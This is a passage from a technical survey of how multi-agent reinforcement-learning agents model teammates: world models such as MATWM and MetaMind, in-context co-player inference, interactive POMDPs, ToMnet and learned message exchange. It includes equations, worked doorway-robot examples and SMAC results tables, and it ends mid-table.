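*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. In its simulation, observers spot moving targets for drones to chase. Agents trained with independent PPO averaged a reward of 125 with their usual partners and 129 when an unfamiliar agent replaced one of those partners. Agents trained with rotating partners averaged 175 with an unfamiliar agent. The difference between 129 and 175 was not statistically significant, with standard deviations above 150, but results this noisy from a single environment also cannot show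 that the two methods are equally good.

### MATWM: a world model for one agent at a time

Independent PPO has no world model, so it needs millions of real steps. MATWM, which Deihim and colleagues presented in June 2025, applies a similar idea to imagined rollouts. All agents use the same Transformer world model, but each rollout follows only one agent and uses only that agent's information:

$$z_t \sim q(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad h_t = f(z_{\le t}, a_{\le t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \sim g(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

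The encoder $q$ turns the agent's observation into a latent state $z_t$, the Transformer $f$ summarises its past latent states and actions in $h_t$, and $g$ predicts its next latent state. Other networks use the same information to predict the reward, the end of the episode and the legal actions. The transition model does not take teammates' actions as input. MATWM numbers each agent's actions differently to identify which agent's experience the shared model is processing. If the first agent's actions are 0, 1 and 2, the second agent's are 3, 4 and 5.

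Deihim and colleagues compare teammates to the computer-controlled opponents in a single-agent Atari game, whose behaviour a world model also has to predict. They train the agents in isolation because, in a joint rollout, an agent could come to rely on information it will not have when it acts, and the memory needed would grow quickly with the size of the team. But with separate rollouts, the agents' imagined states can contradict each other, so MATWM cannot use a critic that evaluates the whole team.

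Instead, it adds a teammate predictor, a second Transformer that estimates each teammate's current action from the agent's own latent states. The agent's policy and critic receive these probabilities as extra inputs. During training, the predictor's loss is

$$L_{\text{team}} = -\sum_{i} \log \hat p^{\,i}_t(a^i_t)$$

where $a^i_t$ is the action teammate $i$ really took and $\hat p^{\,i}_t$ is the predicted distribution. If the predictor gives B an 80% chance of going and B goes, the loss is 0.22, but if B waits, it is 1.61. These errors don't change the encoder, because teammates' actions early in training are often close to random.

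The model also has to be updated as the teammates learn and change their behavior. MATWM trains both the world model and the policies after every real step. It draws the model's training data from a replay memory, where recent experience is much more likely to be chosen. Suppose three quarters of A's records come from a time when B went 20% of the time, and the rest from after B switched to 70%. A model fitted evenly to all of them would put B's chance of going at 32.5%, just below the threshold of about 35%, so A would still go and lose 4 points on average. With a model fitted mainly to recent meetings, A would wait.

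MATWM picks the starting points for imagined rollouts evenly from the whole memory because, as in MAMBA, the imagined steps reflect the teammates' current behaviour.

### Results and ablations

Deihim and colleagues tested MATWM on 12 SMAC maps with four random seeds each, allowing 50,000 real steps on the nine easy maps and 200,000 on the three hard ones. Averaged across the maps, the median win rate was 61.1% for MATWM, 57.1% for MARIE, 45.4% for MAMBA and 24.3% for the best model-free method. MATWM came first on nine maps, but MARIE did slightly better on two of the three hard ones. MATWM's four-point lead over MARIE is small given that the standard deviation exceeds 20 points on several maps, though the researchers call the lead decisive. The comparison shows that a model of one agent at a time can match a model that takes in the whole team's tokens and actions.

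MATWM also learned from images in ten games from the PettingZoo and Melting Pot collections, again with 50,000 steps. In Pistonball, where 20 agents raise and lower pistons to move a ball, it scored 92.6, while the best model-free method scored 8.4. Deihim and colleagues had no other world model to compare it with on these games, so the gap mainly confirms that imagined rollouts help when real experience is scarce.

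The ablations are more informative about the view itself. They show MATWM's score (a win rate in the first three rows and a reward in the others) after the removal of one component, with the full system in the last column:

| Environment | No teammate predictor | Even sampling from memory | Same action numbers for all | Full MATWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 65.0 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| 8m | 0.0 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 65.0 |
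| so_many_baneling | 0.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 56.3 | 52.1 | 38.4 | 54.5 |
| Pistonball | 90.3 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 92.6 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 130.0 | 133.5 | 135.7 | 146.8 |
| Pure Coordination | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The smaller differences may be noise, since the full system won 86% on so_many_baneling in the main results but only 74% here. But a fall to zero on two maps is too large to dismiss. Seven or eight units have to coordinate on these maps, and the world model alone was not enough within 50,000 steps. In Pistonball, removing the predictor made almost no difference, even with 20 agents. The value of predicting teammates seems to depend on how closely their actions must fit together, not just on how many there are.

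MATWM departs from the pure form of this view in two ways. Its teammate predictor treats teammates as distinct from the rest of the surroundings, with actions of their own, and learns from a record of what they actually did. An agent may not be able to get such a record for a rival manufacturer's robot, at least for moments when that robot is out of sight. MATWM's world model is also shared, so it learns from every agent's experience. On the maps where coordination mattered most, MATWM's success therefore depended on information that a fully independent learner would not have.

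Training on recent experience does not completely solve the problem of changing teammates. MATWM's scores sometimes dipped during training before recovering, and Deihim and colleagues suspect that the world model had temporarily lagged behind the agents' changing policies.

### Inferring the partner from the interaction so far

In a more recent version of this view, the model does not need retraining each time a partner behaves differently. The model is a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item from everything before it. Its parameters stay fixed, but it can adjust its predictions as the interaction history it takes as input grows. Researchers call this in-context learning.

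Suppose half of the robots A meets are cautious and go 20% of the time, while the rest are pushy and go 70% of the time. A doesn't know which kind B is, so before their first meeting, its best estimate of the probability that B will go is 0.45. If B then goes three times in a row, Bayes' rule makes the odds that B is pushy $(0.7/0.2)^3$, or about 43 to 1, and the estimate for the next meeting rises to 0.69. A sequence model trained on many such encounters can learn to make nearly the same predictions, even if the training data doesn't identify the two kinds of robot.

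Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game where the agents' interests conflict. Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Defecting is always better in a single round, so independent learners often end up defecting, although both would do better by cooperating.

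Each game lasted 100 rounds. The learning agents played half of their games against other learning agents and half against simple programs. Each program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents weren't told whom they faced, so they had to work it out from the moves.

One of the two learning methods used a world model. Its sequence model predicted observations, rewards and the agent's own actions, after initial training on 200,000 games between random programs. The observation in each round showed both players' previous moves, so the model could learn the partner's behaviour without any record from outside the agent's own experience. In this respect, the method is closer than MATWM to the pure form of the view. To choose an action $a$ after a history $x$, the agent used the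 rule

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, \hat Q(x, a)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the sequence model's prediction of the agent's own action, and $\hat Q$ is the average reward from imagined rollouts over the next 15 rounds. With $\beta = 0.01$, an advantage of 10 points raises the odds of an action by about 10%. The agent then played 20,000 games with the improved policy, retrained the model on all the games so far and repeated the cycle 30 times.

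Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds, as did agents trained with a standard model-free method. But the learning agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers removed the random programs from the training pool, or when they kept the programs but told each agent whom it was facing.

Weis and colleagues explain these results with further experiments. An agent trained only against the random programs learned to identify its opponent during a game and play the best response. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by steering it towards cooperation while taking a larger share of the points. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative. Agents with no need to identify their partner don't learn to adapt during a game, so other agents can't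 influence them in this way.

The last step was less reliable for the model-free agents, which returned to defection with some random seeds. The study also covers only a game with two players, two actions and programs that remember one round. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale, but it is still unknown whether the same training leads to cooperation in a setting as complicated as a StarCraft battle.

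### Responses that no one has observed

Variety helps because it exposes the model to many responses. The view has trouble with responses that the model has never seen, as the theoretical part of the same paper makes clear. A sequence model learns by reducing the difference between the true distribution of histories $P$ and its own distribution $p$, measured by

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, p) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{p(x)}$$

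A history that never occurs has $P(x) = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum, so the model can score perfectly no matter what it predicts would follow an action the agent never takes. In their proof, Weis and colleagues let the model predict the lowest possible reward after every such action. The agent then has no reason to try one, so it never observes anything that contradicts the model.

Suppose A and B have always defected against each other, but B is a program that copies A's previous move. If A cooperated for the next ten rounds, it would lose 1 point in the first and gain 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 8. A model trained only on B's defections may predict a loss of 10. Defecting earns 0, so A keeps defecting. More data would not help, because A and B would make the same moves in every new game.

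Random exploration and random partners reduce this problem. In the initial training games of Weis and colleagues, both players cooperated and defected at random, so the model's training data included many kinds of partners reacting to either move. But with more actions and longer games, random play covers only a tiny part of what could happen. Giving more weight to recent experience could widen the gaps in the data, because rare actions disappear from recent data once the agents settle into a routine. A partner that is still learning may also respond differently when an action is repeated.

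Some actions are also too risky to try. If A has always waited for B at the door, its records don't show whether B would brake if A pulled out in front. Testing this would risk a collision. But if A had inferred from B's behaviour in other situations that B tries to avoid damage, it could expect B to brake without ever having seen it do so.

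## Third view: infer what others want and believe from what they do

On the third view, A infers B's goal and beliefs from B's actions, then uses them to predict B's next action. A can do this even in situations where it has never observed B, because the causes of B's behaviour carry over. Here, a goal is whatever determines B's rewards, and a belief is B's estimate of the state of its surroundings, so neither word implies consciousness. Psychologists call this kind of inference theory of mind.

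Suppose A initially considers B equally likely to be careful or hurried. Careful robots slow down at 90% of obstacles and hurried ones at 30%. After A sees B slow down at two obstacles, Bayes' rule raises the odds that B is careful to $(0.9/0.3)^2$, or 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. A has never seen B react to a robot pulling out in front of it, but A can predict what each kind of robot would do by planning from B's position with that kind's goal. Suppose this planning predicts that a careful robot would brake 95% of the time and a hurried one 20%. A then expects B to brake with probability $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.875$, which leaves a 12.5% chance that B goes. Going is worth 7.5 to the team and waiting about 0.4, so A should go.

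*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes the general method, Bayesian inverse planning. It starts from a forward model, in which an agent's goal and belief produce its actions, and inverts that model:

$$\Pr(g, b_{0:t} \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \;\propto\; \Pr(g)\Pr(b_0) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \Pr(b_k \mid b_{k-1}, s_k)\, \Pr(a_k \mid b_k, g)$$

Here $g$ is B's goal, and $b_k$, $s_k$ and $a_k$ are B's belief, the state and B's action at step $k$. The first factor in the product describes how B's belief changes as B observes the world. The second is the probability that an agent with this belief and goal would choose the observed action. To calculate this probability, A has to assume that B usually picks actions that serve its goal.

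### Beliefs about beliefs

B may be making inferences about A at the same time, in which case B's next action depends on what B thinks A will do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, a paper first published in 2005, extended the POMDP to cover this case. Their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, describes the problem from the position of one agent. For A, it consists of

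$$\langle S \times M_B,\; A_A \times A_B,\; P,\; \Omega_A,\; O_A,\; R_A \rangle$$

The actions, transition probabilities $P$, observations $\Omega_A$ and observation probabilities $O_A$ play the same roles as in a Dec-POMDP. The reward $R_A$ belongs to A alone, so the agents' interests may conflict. The new element is $M_B$, the set of possible models of B. A simple model might consist only of a fixed probability that B goes. An intentional model describes B as a rational agent with its own reward and belief, and that belief may cover models of A.

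A therefore holds a probability distribution over pairs $(s, m_B)$ of a physical state and a model of B. After taking action $a_A$ and receiving observation $o_A$, it updates the distribution as follows:

$$b'_A(s', m'_B) \propto \sum_{s,\,m_B} b_A(s, m_B) \sum_{a_B} \Pr(a_B \mid m_B)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, O_A(o_A \mid s', a) \sum_{o_B} O_B(o_B \mid s', a)\, \mathbf{1}[m'_B = u(m_B, a_B, o_B)]$$

Here $a$ stands for both agents' actions, and $u$ returns the model of B after B receives its own new observation. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For each possible model, A predicts B's action, the physical result, what B would then observe and how B would revise its belief. Because the formula sums over $a_B$, A doesn't need to see B's action and can infer it from the effects.

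Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. An agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. Listening loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is redrawn at random. Each agent can also hear, with 90% accuracy, whether the other's door creaked.

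An ordinary POMDP has to treat B as fixed noise that opens each door 10% of the time and listens otherwise. With an I-POMDP, A also keeps track of what B has probably heard. In a three-round game, after hearing one growl and no creak, A predicts a 96.6% probability that B will listen again, compared with 80% under the noise model. If A hears a creak, it can conclude that the tiger has probably moved and that B will not open a door in the next two rounds. A's expected reward is the same under both models when one round remains, but higher with the I-POMDP in games of two and three rounds.

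A's belief covers B's belief, which covers A's belief, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that nobody can compute the behaviour of agents with such beliefs. A perfectly optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, including its own modelling, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They therefore build the beliefs from the bottom up. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, much like an independent learner under the second view. A level-1 agent holds beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent holds beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on, so the recursion always ends at level 0.

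Cutting off the nesting can make coordination fail, as the doorway example shows. Suppose a level-0 robot expects the other to go 20% of the time. Going is worth 6 to it and waiting 1.2, so it goes. A level-1 robot assumes the other is at level 0, predicts this, and waits. A level-2 robot assumes the other is at level 1 and goes, a level-3 robot waits, and so on. Two robots coordinate if one's level is even and the other's is odd, but two level-1 robots both wait, and two level-2 robots crash. Adding levels doesn't solve the problem, because each robot still needs to be right about the other's level.

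More levels also require much more computation. If an agent considers $M$ models at each level, solving an I-POMDP with $l$ levels requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 100,000 for ten models and five levels. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists two further problems, both of which nesting makes worse: the joint space of states and beliefs can be infinite, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the planning horizon. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) presents a method that replaces the full distribution at each level with a limited set of samples, which eases the problem of large belief spaces but not the growth in the number of plans.

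Current work avoids the explicit calculation. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) stop at level 2 and replace the belief update with training. They write fixed level-0 policies by hand and train several level-1 partners against them. They then freeze those partners and train a robot to play with them. A recurrent network condenses the robot's history into a vector that must contain enough information to identify its current partner. They chose level 2 because the robot must allow for a partner that adapts to it, and because psychology research suggests that people reason only a few levels deep. They report better results than earlier methods with 25 human participants in a cooking game, but concede that people do not always adapt by recursive reasoning.

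### Learning to infer goals from examples

An I-POMDP requires someone to specify the possible models of B. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to build such models from examples. One part of the network turned an agent's past episodes into a vector describing its character, another turned the current episode into a vector describing its momentary mental state, and a third used both to predict the agent's next moves.

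The agents moved around 11-by-11 grids, each containing four objects, and each agent preferred one of the objects. In one experiment, a fifth of the agents received a penalty of 0.5 for every step and the rest a penalty of 0.01, so the agents with the higher penalty usually took whichever object was closest. If an agent made a long detour to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere. If the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less certain, because this behaviour fits both a preference for that object and a high penalty for moving. Rabinowitz and colleagues also swapped objects outside an agent's view and found that ToMnet learned to predict that agents would act on outdated beliefs.

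ToMnet was only an observer. It received the complete grid and every action as input, and it did not have to act on its predictions or coordinate with anyone.

### How MetaMind infers goals and beliefs

MetaMind, which Wang and colleagues presented in a March 2026 preprint, puts this kind of inference inside a world model that an agent uses for planning. To their knowledge, no one had done this before. An agent first learns by itself to explain its actions, and it can check these explanations against its own goal and belief. It then explains other agents' actions in the same way.

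The forward part consists of the encoder $\mathcal{B}$, the transition model $\mathcal{D}$, the reward predictor $\mathcal{R}$ and the estimate of later reward $\mathcal{Q}$. Each also takes a learned goal vector $g$ as input, so the belief $b_t = \mathcal{B}(o_t, g)$ depends on what the agent is trying to do. The training loss is

$$L_0 = \sum_t \varsigma^t \Big( \|\mathcal{D}(b_t, a_t, g) - \text{sg}[\mathcal{B}(o_{t+1}, g)]\|^2 + \ell(\tilde r_t, r_t) + \ell(\tilde q_t, q_t) \Big)$$

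The factor $\varsigma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. $\text{sg}$ marks a target that training leaves unchanged, and $\ell$ is a form of cross-entropy. A tilde marks a prediction, $r_t$ is the reward received, and $q_t$ is that reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows.

Two inverse networks run in the other direction. $\Psi$ estimates the goal from the actions so far, $\hat g_t = \Psi(a_{<t}, \hat g_{t-1})$, and $\Omega$ estimates the belief behind an action, $\hat b_t = \Omega(a_t, \hat g_t)$. During training, the algorithm compares both estimates with the agent's actual goal and belief:

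$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_t \Big( \|\Psi(a_{<t}, \hat g_{t-1}) - g\|^2 + \|\Omega(a_t, \text{sg}[\hat g_t]) - b_t\|^2 \Big)$$

Different goals and beliefs can lead to the same action, so Wang and colleagues add a check that they call self-reflection. It feeds the inferred belief and goal into the agent's own policy $\pi$ and measures how far the resulting action is from the real one:

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t \|\pi(\hat b_t, \hat g_t) - a_t\|^2$$

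This check penalises explanations that would not have produced the observed behaviour, but it can't distinguish between explanations that would. For example, B might wait at the door because it expects A to go, or because it has nothing to do on the other side. Both explanations predict the waiting, so both pass the check.

Extending the method to other agents requires no new loss. A passes the actions it has seen B perform through its own $\Psi$ and $\Omega$, as if A had performed them, to get estimates $\hat g^{AB}$ and $\hat b^{AB}$ of B's goal and belief. A's own transition model then predicts B's next belief $\tilde b^{AB}$, and A's own policy predicts B's next action. This is a single level of nesting, because the estimate contains no separate representation of B's model of A.

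Finally, a Transformer module $\mathcal{E}$ merges the estimates for all visible agents into one vector, the collective belief, in a way that doesn't depend on the order in which they are listed. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{col}} = \big\| \mathcal{E}\big(\{\tilde b^{\,Aj}_{t+1}, \hat g^{\,Aj}_t\}_j\big) - \text{sg}[b^A_{t+1}] \big\|^2$$

where $j$ runs over the agents around A. The target is A's own next belief. This makes the collective belief useful for predicting what A will experience, which is what A's planner needs. But no term in the loss compares the estimate of B's belief with what B believes, so a small $L_{\text{col}}$ is no proof of accurate collective awareness.

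### When behaviour reveals a goal

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this inference identifies the right goal. They assume a finite list of known goals $g^1, \dots, g^K$, one of which, $g^*$, is B's true goal. A watches B for $H$ steps. For each candidate goal, A predicts every action of B from the one before and records the error:

$$\phi_t(g) = a_{t+1} - \pi\big(\mathcal{D}(\Omega(a_t, g), a_t, g),\, g\big)$$

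Stacking the $H-1$ errors gives a long vector $\Phi_H(g)$, and A selects the goal for which this vector is shortest. Two quantities determine whether the selection is correct. The margin $\kappa$ is the smallest distance between $\Phi_H(g^*)$ and the error vector of any other goal. The mismatch $\delta$ measures how much B differs from A's model of it:

$$\delta = \Big( \sum_{t=0}^{H-2} e_t^2 \Big)^{1/2}, \qquad e_t = p_t + \xi_\pi (d_t + \xi_{\mathcal D}\, c_t)$$

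Here, $p_t$ is the difference between B's policy and A's, $d_t$ is the difference between their transition models, and $c_t$ is the error in the inferred belief. The constants $\xi_\pi$ and $\xi_{\mathcal D}$ limit how much the outputs of the policy and the transition model can change when the belief changes.

The theorem is that A picks the true goal if $\delta < \kappa/2$. The true goal's error vector has length at most $\delta$. Any other goal's error vector is at least $\kappa$ away from it, so its length is at least $\kappa - \delta$, which is more than $\delta$.

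A second theorem gives a number of steps that is sufficient:

$$H \ge 1 + m(\lfloor L \rfloor + 1), \qquad L = \left( \frac{4\delta}{\rho\sqrt{\beta}} \right)^2$$

The brackets $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ mean rounding down, and $\rho$ is the smallest distance between two goal vectors on the list. The numbers $m$ and $\beta$ describe how revealing B's behaviour is. If the goal shifts by a small distance $\epsilon$ in any direction, the squared changes in the errors over any $m$ consecutive steps must add up to at least $\beta\epsilon^2$. The proof also requires the goals to be close enough together for a linear approximation to hold. With $m = 2$ and $\rho = \beta = 1$, A must watch B for 11 steps if $\delta = 0.5$ and 35 if $\delta = 1$.

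Under this bound, watching for longer does not always guarantee that A will succeed, because $\delta$ is a sum over the steps watched. If B differs from A's model by the same amount $e$ at every step, then $\delta = e\sqrt{H-1}$, and both sides of the inequality grow with $H$. In the example above, three steps are enough for $e = 0.1$. For $e = 0.2$, watching for 11 steps raises the requirement to 15, watching for 15 raises it to 19, and no number of steps is ever enough. Watching for longer helps when B's behaviour is uninformative, but the bound gives no guarantee if B differs too much from A's model.

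Wang and colleagues report no measured values of $\delta$, $\rho$ or $\beta$, so it is unclear whether their trained agents meet the conditions. In practice, identification took an average of 5.3 steps for models trained on a single SMAC map and 12.3 for a model trained on all 13 maps, which had more goals to tell apart.

### Results on 13 maps

Wang and colleagues compared MetaMind with MARIE, MAPPO and DCWMC, a decentralised world model from 2025 whose agents exchange learned messages. Every method had 400,000 real steps on corridor, 200,000 on 3s_vs_5z and 2c_vs_64zg, and 100,000 on the other maps. The table shows win rates in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. The second column gives the number of goals Wang and colleagues defined for the team.

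| Map | Goals | MetaMind | MARIE | DCWMC | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2m_vs_1z | 1 | 91.7 (6.2) | 93.1 (3.3) | 75.1 (10.3) | 84.6 (8.1) |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 1 | 93.2 (5.4) | 96.1 (7.5) | 80.4 (9.2) | 93.1 (6.1) |
| 3m | 1 | 95.5 (3.1) | 96.2 (1.1) | 72.1 (10.7) | 82.3 (11.9) |
| 8m | 1 | 89.1 (7.7) | 84.1 (7.2) | 70.5 (12.8) | 69.4 (17.8) |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 95.1 (2.1) | 97.3 (1.9) | 63.4 (9.0) | 6.8 (3.2) |
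| 3s_vs_4z | 1 | 77.3 (9.3) | 71.2 (8.5) | 41.3 (17.2) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| 3s_vs_5z | 1 | 80.4 (7.3) | 72.4 (13.2) | 46.1 (12.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1 | 29.8 (11.2) | 23.5 (15.1) | 9.5 (4.5) | 5.2 (10.3) |
| so_many_baneling | not listed | 92.7 (5.1) | 91.8 (6.8) | 54.7 (18.9) | 31.3 (19.4) |
| corridor | 1 | 76.8 (14.2) | 72.5 (16.1) | 41.2 (15.7) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| 2s3z | 2 | 84.6 (6.7) | 82.3 (8.5) | 54.8 (11.3) | 31.2 (14.2) |
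| 1c3s5z | 3 | 87.6 (8.3) | 85.0 (9.4) | 58.6 (29.2) | 18.4 (11.0) |
| MMM | 3 | 85.7 (3.6) | 83.2 (7.1) | 68.1 (10.3) | 11.2 (3.5) |

Averaged over the maps, MetaMind won 83.0% of its battles, MARIE 80.7%, DCWMC 56.6% and MAPPO 33.3%. MetaMind clearly beat the other decentralised model, which is impressive because its agents neither pooled their observations nor exchanged messages. It roughly tied with MARIE, which did better on four easy maps.

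These results are weak evidence about goal inference, because at least nine of the 13 maps had only one goal to infer. Wang and colleagues assign goals by type of unit, so a team of identical units shares a single goal. They write that MetaMind's advantage is greatest on maps with mixed teams, but the maps they cite as evidence, 3s_vs_4z, 3s_vs_5z and corridor, all have teams of identical units. On the three maps with two or three goals, MetaMind led MARIE by only 2.3 to 2.6 points, less than either method's standard deviation.

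Inferring beliefs may still have helped on the single-goal maps, but the comparison with MARIE can't separate that effect from the effect of planning. MetaMind plans while it acts and MARIE does not, and no ablation tests MetaMind without its inverse networks.

MetaMind's win rate on 2c_vs_64zg is 29.8% in the table but 43.0% in Wang and colleagues' test of different planning horizons. The horizon may explain the difference, since the test used 15 steps and their listed setting is 30. Still, this 13-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than MetaMind's lead over MARIE on any map.

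### Where the inference can go wrong

MetaMind's transfer step assumes that others resemble the observer. Suppose B is a heavy robot that needs three metres to stop, while A needs one. B routinely brakes three metres before the door. A would brake that early only if it saw something in the way, so its inverse network infers that B has seen an obstacle. In the theorem, such differences increase $p_t$ and $d_t$. SMAC hardly tests this assumption, because the teammates in the main comparison learned by the same method and most teams consist of identical units.

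A could instead learn about B from B's past actions. *Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes splitting a world model's internal state into one part for the environment and one for the teammate, $z_t = [z^{\text{env}}_t, z^{\text{team}}_t]$. The second part would learn to predict the teammate's observed actions, using a loss much like that of MATWM's teammate predictor plus a term that keeps the estimate steady over time. A would then model a heavy robot as heavy, but it would need examples of similar partners during training. The paper describes the design and a plan for testing it but has no results yet.

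Even between identical robots, one behaviour can fit several goals. An I-POMDP keeps a probability for each explanation. MetaMind keeps a single estimate, and minimising squared error pushes that estimate towards the average of the possibilities. If half of the robots that approach the door go through it and half turn off to a charger just in front of it, the estimate with the lowest squared error lies midway between the two goals and may describe neither. Choosing the nearest goal on the list doesn't help much. If A settles on the charger, it goes and the team earns 0 on average, whereas an agent that considered both possibilities would wait and earn 4.5. The belief estimate has a similar weakness. $\Omega$ works from one action and the estimated goal, so with a fixed goal it returns the same belief every time B waits, whatever B has seen.

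The method also requires A to see what B does. If B is behind a wall, A has no trajectory to interpret. An I-POMDP can use indirect evidence, such as a creaking door, but $\Psi$ and $\Omega$ take B's observed actions as input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method's estimates, and the plans based on them, become unreliable when important partners stay hidden. They suggest that agents in such cases send one another short messages about their beliefs.

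## Fourth view: let agents exchange messages and plans

An agent may know something that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose robot B stands at a window and can see which of 16 rooms contains a parcel, while A can fetch the parcel but can't see it. B stands still in all 16 cases, so A learns nothing from watching it, however well A models B's goals. A four-bit message from B would identify the room. Messages can also reveal a choice before anyone acts on it. At the doorway, a single bit from B can be worth about seven points to the team.

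The fourth view therefore relies on messages, which don't require a central controller but do require a code that sender and receiver understand in the same way. Engineers can write such a code by hand, but much of the recent research is about whether agents can learn one.

### Learning a shared code

Predictive coding is the theory that a brain learns by predicting its own sensory input and correcting the errors. Collective predictive coding extends this to groups. It treats language as shared knowledge that forms because it helps each member predict its own observations.

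Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, applied the idea to two agents, A and B. Each has its own recurrent world model, and a message $m$ enters both models when they predict their next internal states $s$:

$$p(s^i_t \mid s^i_{t-1}, m_{t-1}, a^i_{t-1}), \qquad i \in \{A, B\}$$

In principle, the pair should minimise a joint loss called the collective free energy:

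$$F = \sum_t \Big[ \sum_{i} \big( L^i_{\text{rec},t} + L^i_{\text{KL},t} \big) + \text{KL}\big( q(m_{t-1} \mid s^A_{t-1}, s^B_{t-1}) \,\|\, p(m_{t-1}) \big) \Big]$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing an agent's observation, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the difference between the internal state the agent predicted and the one it inferred after observing. The last term compares the message that fits both agents' states with the message expected beforehand. Neither agent can compute this term because it requires the other's internal state.

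Nomura and colleagues therefore split the message distribution into a product with one factor per agent:

$$q(m_t \mid s^A_t, s^B_t) \propto q(m^A_t \mid s^A_t)\; q(m^B_t \mid s^B_t)$$

Each agent now infers its own version of the message and uses the other's version as its prior expectation, so the last term measures how much the two versions disagree. The agents exchange only sampled messages, so they estimate the disagreement with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. In its usual form, with the distance measure that Nomura and colleagues chose, A's loss is

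$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(-\|m^A_t - m^B_t\|^2/2)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(-\|m^A_t - m^B_k\|^2/2)}$$

where $m^B_1, \dots, m^B_N$ are B's messages from different moments, including the present one. The loss is low if A's message is closer to B's message from the same moment than to B's other messages. If both agents always sent the same constant message, they would agree perfectly but tell each other nothing. Their loss would then be 0, whereas messages that match only at the right moments can bring it below 0.

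Before acting, the agents exchange their inferred messages for the last ten steps. Each agent then compares its own message sequence with the one it received and keeps whichever better explains its own past observations.

In the experiment, the two agents together moved a point along a star-shaped curve. Agent A saw the point's horizontal position exactly but its vertical position only as one of a few bins, and agent B saw the reverse. With a single bin, each agent saw only one coordinate, although each agent's movements affected both. Nomura and colleagues compared the messaging agents with isolated agents and with "brain-connected" agents, whose message network could read both internal states. All three pairs did about equally well when both agents saw everything. When their view was limited at all, the connected pair traced the curve best, the messaging pair came second and the isolated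 pair came last. The messaging pair's lead over the isolated pair grew as the number of bins fell.

When the researchers switched off the exchange between trained messaging agents, performance clearly and consistently suffered only in the one-bin case. With more bins, much of the messaging agents' advantage over isolated agents may come from training, since learning to match B's messages gives A practice in inferring what B sees. The agents also didn't have to discover how to coordinate, because they learned their policies by imitating 2,000 expert demonstrations for each setting, which already showed coordinated movement.

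### Learning messages without demonstrations

*Dreamer-CPC* replaces imitation with reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. Each agent adds a message module with its own memory $\xi$ to its world model:

$$\xi_t = g(\xi_{t-1}, \mathbf{m}_{t-1}), \qquad \hat m_t \sim p(\cdot \mid \xi_t), \qquad m_t \sim q(\cdot \mid \xi_t, h_t, z_t)$$

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \hat{\mathbf{m}}_t), \qquad \hat o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t, \mathbf{m}_t)$$

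Bold letters stand for the messages of all agents. The module predicts a message $\hat m_t$ from earlier messages alone, then infers the actual message $m_t$ from the world model's state, which summarises everything the agent has observed. A penalty on the difference between the distributions of $\hat m_t$ and $m_t$ keeps the messages predictable.

Each agent treats the others' messages as fixed inputs, so B's errors never change how A composes its messages. A's messages still become informative because they help A's own model reconstruct A's observations. The sender needs no reward for being helpful, which is convenient if the robots belong to different owners. But every owner has to train messages this way, because messages trained to increase a robot's own reward might be misleading.

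The researchers tested the method on two tasks, each with two agents. The first, Observer, resembles the parcel example. One agent cannot move but sees which cell of a 4-by-4 grid hides a reward. The other moves and digs, gaining 1 point for digging in the right cell and losing 0.01 for any other action. In the second task, CatchApple, a stationary agent that never receives a reward watches objects fall, some of them diagonally, and loses sight of them in one row. Its partner has to move a catcher into the right column before seeing where the object lands.

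The table shows the partner's average return over ten training runs, leaving out the best and worst quarters. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Method | Observer | CatchApple |
|---|---|---|
| World models with shared observations | 53.6 | 38.2 |
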